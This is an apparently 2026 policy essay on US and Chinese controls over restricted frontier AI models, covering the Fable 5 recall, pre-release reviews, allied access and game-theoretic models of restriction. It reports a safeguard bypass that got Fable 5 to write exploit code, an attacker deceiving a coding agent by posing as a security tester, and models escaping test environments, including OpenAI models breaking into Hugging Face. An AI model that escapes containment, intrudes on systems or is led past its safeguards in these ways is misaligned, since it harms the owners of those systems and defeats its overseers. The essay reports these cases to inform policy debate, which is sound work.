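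The disclaimer in section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but not their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models under a different law.

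### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As with their later versions, the two were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence to export either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. It also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer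 Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the recalled model reached hundreds of millions of people. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped foreigners in the United States from using the models, so it switched both models off for everyone.

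### How using a model became an export

American export controls usually work through published lists of goods, destinations and customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bypass those lists with an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic had the usual form, but it was unprecedented in applying to every foreigner in the world.

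The restriction applied to foreigners in the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. The rule makes sense for blueprints and source code, because the engineer can take the knowledge home.

It is much less clear that typing a question into Fable 5 counts as an export, because the user receives an answer but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS issued three opinions on remotely used software between 2009 and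 2014. Companies have since relied on those opinions to treat remote use as not being an export, as long as the software itself isn't transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

The government's best reply is that distillation lets a user obtain part of the technology from the model's answers. But the Harvard essay persuasively notes that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If object code isn't a controlled release despite that risk, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one. The government's theory is stronger for any foreign engineers at Anthropic who handle the weights directly.

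Another problem was that the letter applied to every foreigner regardless of country, while one of the two provisions Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about such users, but found no precedent for using the provision so broadly. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later.

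### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

In his letter, Lutnick gave a general reason, his fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models (Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a fuller explanation when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the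 letter, and argued that the law didn't require them to.

Anthropic's account is much more detailed. On 12 June the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, said the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

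If those results are right, the bypass added nothing to what an attacker could already do, and cutting off Fable 5 prevented very little harm. Comparing the bypass with what attackers could already do is the right test, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer. But that test doesn't account for future bypasses. Underneath its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who learned of one harmless bypass within days of the launch might reasonably have worried that the next would expose more dangerous abilities. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It replied that no developer can rule this out, and that a government that recalled models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly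 all new releases.

CAISI's view is unclear from the record. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Yet Kessler named CAISI when a congresswoman asked who had assessed the risk. Officials may have thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for this model, though nobody can tell without seeing the assessment.

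### How the controls ended

On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to one developer's models, what criteria Lutnick would use to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, clearing Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list. The clearance covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, Reddie noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and standards, on which he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights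 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the terms, the Washington Examiner reported in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense because the government knew exactly which organisations would be using Mythos 5, while bringing back Fable 5 meant relying on its safeguards to prevent misuse by anyone with an account.

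Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing.

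### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The request came before the executive order's August deadline for setting the threshold that determines which models qualify.

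OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's public comment also suggests that the government had a real say. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

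OpenAI had rated the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its own "Critical" cyber threshold. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. The company objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary users. General release followed on 9 July, after OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

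### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself, and many observers had expected to read the framework. But an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the White House would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

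Most of the available information comes from people briefed on a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

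The White House did not let companies scan or photograph the document, so they had to remember its contents. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quotes one source who summed up the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". It also reports that in September, sources still had no answer on who would review the models or how to approach the government.

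OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and Meta and Nvidia also attended the meeting. Smaller developers complained, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments.

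*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed that open-weight models are exempt from the framework's review. This looks backwards for safety, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but not weights it has already published. The exemption has a practical defence. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That explains why the framework leaves out Chinese developers, but not why an American developer about to publish the weights of an equally capable model should skip a review that its closed rivals go through. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could even help Chinese companies.

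GPT-6 Astra went through the voluntary process soon afterwards. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber abilities, so it slowed development under its published safety framework and told the White House it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The government then reviewed the model. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman noted that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it". OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September.

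| Model | What the government did | Legal force | Public reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opposed wider access in the spring | None known | Security, computing power | Anthropic expanded access on 2 June |
| Mythos 5 | Required a licence for all foreigners | "Is informed" letter | Foreign military intelligence | Cleared for listed partners after 14 days |
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for all foreigners | "Is informed" letter | Foreign military intelligence | Controls lifted after 18 days |
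| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a release to selected partners | Request | Security | General release after 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model before release | Voluntary review | Possible "Critical" cyber ability | Released by 9 September |

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued from the start that the order would create an involuntary licensing system in practice. By 26 June he thought events had proved him right, as he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

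The critics' best evidence is Kessler's testimony. A congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that didn't follow the order's pathway, and that companies now knew it. A review offered with that warning is not very voluntary. Still, no major developer is on record as refusing a review, so nobody knows what the government would do if one did. The threat would be much weaker if a court rejected the legal theory behind the June letter.

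Critics also worry that officials could use secret criteria to punish companies they dislike. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling concerned a different department and a different measure, so it doesn't show that the June letter was retaliation. But it is a good reason to want published criteria, because without them outsiders can't tell an honest decision from a vindictive one. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

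Defenders of secrecy argue that publishing the tests would help adversaries. Attackers could use a detailed benchmark for dangerous hacking to learn which techniques American officials fear most and how to draw them out of a model. A developer could also use it to train a dangerous model to look harmless. These risks are strong reasons to hide the test questions, weaker reasons to hide the threshold, and very weak reasons to hide the framework. A foreign spy gains little from learning which office a developer should call, how long a review lasts or whether the developer can appeal. The official who defended the decision not to publish in August didn't offer a security reason.

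### A public threshold with classified tests

One proposed compromise is to publish the threshold but keep the tests secret. For example, the government might announce that it will review any model that can take over a well-defended company network without human help in at least half of its attempts. Developers could then build their own practice networks to estimate whether their models meet the threshold, while the NSA kept its test network secret. Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach within export law, in which BIS could publish a control that applies to every developer's models once it knows which technical features concern it. The United States once regulated encryption exports in a comparable way, by key length.

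OpenAI's experience suggests that this can work. The company had published its definition of "Critical" in advance and slowed Astra's development when it could not rule that level out. But a developer following its own rule is an easier case than a government imposing one. A company that failed a secret test would still have to take the NSA's word for the result, unless a judge or a reviewer with a security clearance could check it. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any restriction for similar reasons.

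A published threshold would also need frequent revision. One based on the best model's results in the British tests in April would probably cover most new frontier models by now.

A threshold for ability would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 either, because everyone agreed that the underlying model was dangerous and the dispute was about its safeguards. Safeguards need a second standard, which Anthropic has started to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability. A government would want its own people to do the scoring, but even a rough public scale would have given Lutnick and Anthropic something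 specific to argue about on 12 June.

If the threshold is public, announcing that a model is covered also tells rivals that somebody has built a system with at least that much ability. This reveals almost nothing about commercial models, since developers already publish their test results. It would reveal more about a model that a company or an intelligence agency was keeping secret, but the government could avoid that by keeping the designation secret too.

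### Deciding by rule and deciding by discretion

The June episode shows why officials want discretion. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers before launch, and together they had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The government still acted on a report it received only after the models' release. A rule that covered only pre-release testing would have given it no way to respond. Lutnick could act within days and then loosen the restriction in stages as he learned more.

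It also shows the problems with government discretion that has no written limits. An order about foreigners cut off Americans, apparently because its drafters had not worked out what compliance would require, or did not mind. Anthropic could not know what would satisfy the government. In June, OpenAI accepted limits on a model it rated below "Critical", but by September it had released one it treated as "Critical". The government may have applied a consistent standard throughout, and perhaps trusted Astra's safeguards more, but no other developer could have worked out that standard from the two decisions.

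A rule could allow emergency suspensions but limit how long they last. For instance, officials could suspend a model immediately, but they would have to give the developer written reasons within a few days, and the suspension would lapse after two weeks unless a court or another agency extended it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only slightly longer than two weeks, so such a rule might not have hampered the government much.

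The latest change came on 3 December, when officials met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has met those deadlines, but they have no comparable way to check compliance with the August framework. The reported commitments concern how companies monitor their own models. There are still no published release criteria, so a developer can't look up what would lead the government to restrict a model.

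## How China and allied governments handled restricted models

China also reviews AI models before launch, and its review is compulsory for companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that, depending on the service, a company may have to file it with regulators and complete a security assessment before launch. Other duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, continue afterwards. The binding regulation, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, also lets officials inspect the underlying model's training data, the labels people added to it, and the algorithms.

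24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, describes pass marks for forbidden content in Chinese AI rules that took effect in November 2025. At least 96% of a model's training material must count as safe, and a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions likely to draw an unwanted answer. Unsafe material includes violence, discrimination and anything that encourages the subversion of state power.

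MacCarthy thinks Beijing could easily adapt this system to restrict models for safety reasons. Beijing has the officials and the legal powers to do so. But counting refusals only tests a model's safeguards, and a government worried about hacking needs to know what the model can do once someone removes them. Chinese regulators would need something like the British cyber ranges to measure that.

The review also has gaps for limited-access systems. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. By the same logic, a company that kept a powerful model for its own staff would apparently not have to file it.

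Chinese officials worry about more than forbidden content. In September the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. The preface warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. According to Zhao, the framework also names models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and it does not include the right, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside evaluators to stay inside a company while it trains a model.

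Guidance can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators could use the framework as a standard when supervising companies. This gives Chinese developers a reason to follow it, much as American developers had a reason to join the voluntary review once Kessler mentioned the government's other tools.

### Reports that Beijing would close its best models

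On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its unnamed sources said Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai had attended the meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Capacity's *China considers export controls on AI* cited a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry had raised the possibility of limiting foreign downloads of model weights. The research firm Trivium China thought Beijing had watched Washington control access to Mythos and wanted a similar power (*Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, 2026).

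A week later MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, but the reporting didn't support anything that definite. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* noted that officials had decided nothing. There had been some meetings and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China.

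The first official text came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concerned AI. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any one of three thresholds, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

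- training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- "global leading" capability, meaning a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or volume of use.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third threshold could cover a popular but fairly weak model, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking.

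Separate entries cover whether a model is dangerous, which none of the three directly measures. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and a licence requirement for AI that helps people find vulnerabilities.

The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models. The commerce ministry said the test was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country, according to official answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A foreigner who uses a model through an app receives only its answers. This is almost the opposite of the US Commerce Department's position in June.

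| How a model reaches foreigners | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They use it through an app or an online connection | Licence required | Not an export |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence required | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs it on other companies' servers abroad | Licence required | Licence required above a threshold |
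| The developer publishes the weights | Did not arise, since both models were closed | Automatic licence |

The Chinese version fits the ordinary meaning of "export" better and harms foreign customers less. But it would also do less to stop foreign attackers, who could do a lot of harm with an online model without having its weights.

Most of this is still a proposal. Only a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies that they cannot yet rely on the promised easy treatment of open-source releases. Registration has not stopped such releases so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

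Some companies have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. They connect these moves to the government's proposal. That is plausible for Tencent, but Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more from paid access.

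The claim that Beijing wants its strongest models closed is partly right. Officials have discussed closing them and are giving themselves the power to refuse a licence. But the October draft doesn't require closed models, and it makes publishing weights easier than installing a model for a foreign customer. The claim about approved users has even less support. The closest evidence in the ministry's answers is a promise of easier technology exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

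### The request in Singapore

At a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos Preview. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, a type of unofficial meeting that often prepares the way for formal talks. The New York Times first reported the exchange in May. According to Telecom Live's account of that report, officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the exchange. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

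They may well be right, since Chinese think tanks often work closely with the state. But this is an inference, and a researcher could also have wanted to study the most talked-about model in the world.

The officials were alarmed about China using the model, since China already knew it existed and could read its test results. Of the five levels of disclosure, Beijing had the first two and much of the third, and the request was for the fourth. With access, Chinese engineers could have searched their own hospitals and power grids for flaws, but they could also have searched American ones or collected the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic couldn't have allowed the defensive searches without making the other uses easier, though it could have monitored the queries.

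In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported. He also called for stronger AI security in general. A government that knows about such a model but has no access to it can tell its hospitals to install updates faster and can fund a model of its own, but it cannot find out which flaws the restricted model would exploit in its networks. China, which lacks access, still gets some of the benefit, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw that Mythos found, Chinese users receive the update too.

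MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers often use American models through overseas proxies, and that the authorities have tolerated this, although officials recently told users to remove Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance flaws. Proxies help much less with a model that only vetted organisations can use. Restricting Mythos therefore left China knowing about an ability it couldn't try out, which is probably the most worrying combination for a security ministry.

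If Beijing did authorize the request, American officials could reasonably conclude that China had nothing as good in April. Asking for access is therefore also a form of disclosure, and a government that expects a refusal has a reason not to ask.

### What allies got, and what they lost in June

Britain had the best access of any ally whose position is public. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and May, and in July it worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, on an assessment of Kimi K3. None of the eight other European agencies that POLITICO contacted reported anything better than Germany's talks with Anthropic, so their position seems to have been much like Beijing's.

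Anthropic's 2 June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries. That number doesn't show whether the governments in Tokyo or Brussels, for example, could use the model. A bank in an allied country may have had access before the agency that defends that country's networks.

Ten days later, the American export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by the University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), gives the most detailed account of how this affected allies. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Customers who had bought access through a large cloud company lost it too, because the order bound Anthropic, which withdrew the models from every platform at once. Some businesses had built the models into their daily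 operations, and their work stopped halfway through.

Mythos 5 returned on 26 June only for approved US institutions, so foreign partners had to wait until the controls ended four days later. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The immediate damage to allied cyber defence was probably small. Few allied organisations had Mythos 5, which was three days old when the order arrived, and Fable 5's safeguards limited what defenders could do with it. The main loss was allies' confidence that they could base plans on American models.

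The unpublished August framework hasn't restored that confidence, because it is unclear whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra, which had been through the American review, suggest that the framework doesn't forbid all sharing. But the results came out on 1 December, almost three months after the model went on sale, so they don't show whether an ally can test a covered model before release. They also don't show whether OpenAI needed permission.

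### The case for self-reliance

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the events of June that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the United States can revoke it within days. The obvious response is for allies to build their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to Europe's decision to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States, although a close ally, could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis.

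Frontier AI is hard for other countries to duplicate. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Britain's public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Countries that build data centres at home often still depend on other countries. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

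The two authors therefore recommend that a country keep copies of good open-weight models and own enough computers to run them for its government and critical infrastructure. They put the cost at tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for training a frontier model. They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to practise switching to the open-weight model.

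This plan gives a country a fallback that is weaker than the best closed models. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the model failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 recent flaws in a browser component, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average. The closed models had their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. Much of a defender's work is log analysis and code review, which don't require the best model.

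The best open-weight models are also mostly Chinese, so China's October draft controls matter to America's allies. The draft would exempt models that are already public. Future models above the thresholds would need a licence that is granted automatically, but Beijing could later make it harder to get. The United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models as well. The draft strengthens the advice Woodward and Rogoyski gave in August, before it appeared, to store the weights rather than rely on a hosting service.

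Some people think June was an aberration, because the controls lasted 18 days and a long shutdown would be expensive for American developers, who earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. A stored model and a tested backup are cheap enough to be worth having even if June was an aberration. A national attempt to train a frontier model is not, and the authors think spending the money on patching and other basic security would protect most countries better.

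### Whether to share with allied defenders

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the producer state faces a dilemma because the abilities that justify restricting a model are also the ones that allied defenders need. If the United States withholds such a model from a friendly country, those attacking that country may still get similar abilities from an open-weight model or a stolen account.

They mainly propose that developers set up privileged access in advance. National cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries would keep their access even when a government cut off everyone else. Producer governments would publish their criteria for restrictions, and allies would negotiate standing assurances of advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. Under such a scheme, Lutnick's letter might have come with a list of exempt allied agencies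 on 12 June. Instead, a list of American institutions came two weeks later.

Restrictions on American models can push cyber defenders towards Chinese ones, as happened in July. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

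The first argument against wider sharing is that it is hard to tell who is a defender. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, after falsely presenting the work to it as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This account comes from Anthropic alone, but the trick is obvious. Each new category of trusted user gives attackers another identity to steal or imitate, and a hospital or water company is much easier to impersonate than a national agency.

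More access also gives a rival more chances to distill the model. An allied agency might use a shared model for offensive operations, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos, and the United States might not approve of its targets.

Control over access also gives Washington leverage. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Guaranteeing allies unconditional access would weaken that leverage. This argument is based on American interests, and the allies' reaction in June suggests that using the leverage too often would encourage them to seek AI systems elsewhere.

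Testers who receive a model without safeguards may also fail to contain it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment the company had believed was isolated. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's most experienced government testers. According to Ding and Anderson, it didn't try to break into other companies' websites, but the escape of a stronger model from a less experienced agency might do more harm.

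These objections are weakest against giving a few national agencies access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The agencies are easy to identify, the developer can log their queries and cut them off, and they would generate too few outputs to be very useful for distillation. Thousands of infrastructure operators are harder to vet, and many could benefit if their national agency ran the model on their software and sent them fixes. Versions without safeguards call for more caution, and before handing one over, a developer could reasonably ask an allied agency to show that its test environment is secure.

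## Formal models of whether to tell a rival

Nobody can observe how Beijing would have behaved in 2026 if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret, but game-theoretic models can show what a self-interested state would do under similar incentives. In these games, a set of choices is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

### A restriction game

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a model dangerous enough to restrict. Each state either restricts its model or lets the developer publish the weights. One release gives everyone the dangerous ability, including criminals in both countries, and a second release adds no further harm.

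Suppose that any release lowers each state's payoff by 4 (all numbers here are invented). A state that releases alone gains 3 in users, revenue and influence, while the other loses a further 1 because its customers leave. If both release, they split the market and gain 1 each. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| A releases | −1, −5 | −3, −3 |

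If B restricts, A does better by restricting too (0 rather than −1). If B releases, A does better by releasing (−3 rather than −5), because its restriction no longer protects anybody. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both states restrict and one in which neither does. Both states prefer the first, but A will restrict only if it trusts B enough to do the same. If A thinks B will restrict with probability *q*, restricting gives A −5(1 − *q*) on average and releasing gives −*q* − 3(1 − *q*). Restricting is better when *q* is above two-thirds.

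The harm from a release, *h*, determines what kind of problem the states have:

- If *h* is below 1, both release and both are better off for it.
- If *h* is between 1 and 3, each state gains by releasing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.
- If *h* is above 3, both can restrict, provided each thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least 2/(*h* − 1). At a harm of 8, that is only 29%.

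A promise helps most when the harm is above 3. If B's promise raises A's confidence from 50% to 80%, A switches from releasing to restricting, and B then has a good reason to keep its word. But the promise is weak evidence of B's intentions, because a B that secretly planned to release would also want A to restrict (−1 is better than −3). A should therefore look for other evidence, such as a law that lets B's government stop a release. Neither superpower can offer much evidence of this kind. The American review exempts open-weight models, and China's draft export rules would automatically license the publication of weights.

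A state may also worry about being the only one to promise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) discusses a solution called an assurance contract, which binds nobody until every competitor has signed. The paper is about companies that pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, but states could use the same device.

If the harm is only 2, a promise alone won't stop B from releasing, because B gains 1 by breaking it. A penalty larger than 1 would fix this. A quick response from A might also work. Once B has released, A's best reply is to release as well, which cuts B's payoff from 1 to −1. B then gains from breaking the promise only if it has the market to itself for more than half of the period that matters.

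All of this assumes that one release is enough to spread the ability everywhere, which fits open-weight models well. Treating each state as a single decision-maker with an equally good model is less realistic. If A faces four developers and each independently has a 90% chance of restricting, the chance that all four do is 66%, just under the two-thirds that A needs. But some developers may restrain themselves without any agreement, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

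### Racing when the leader always wins

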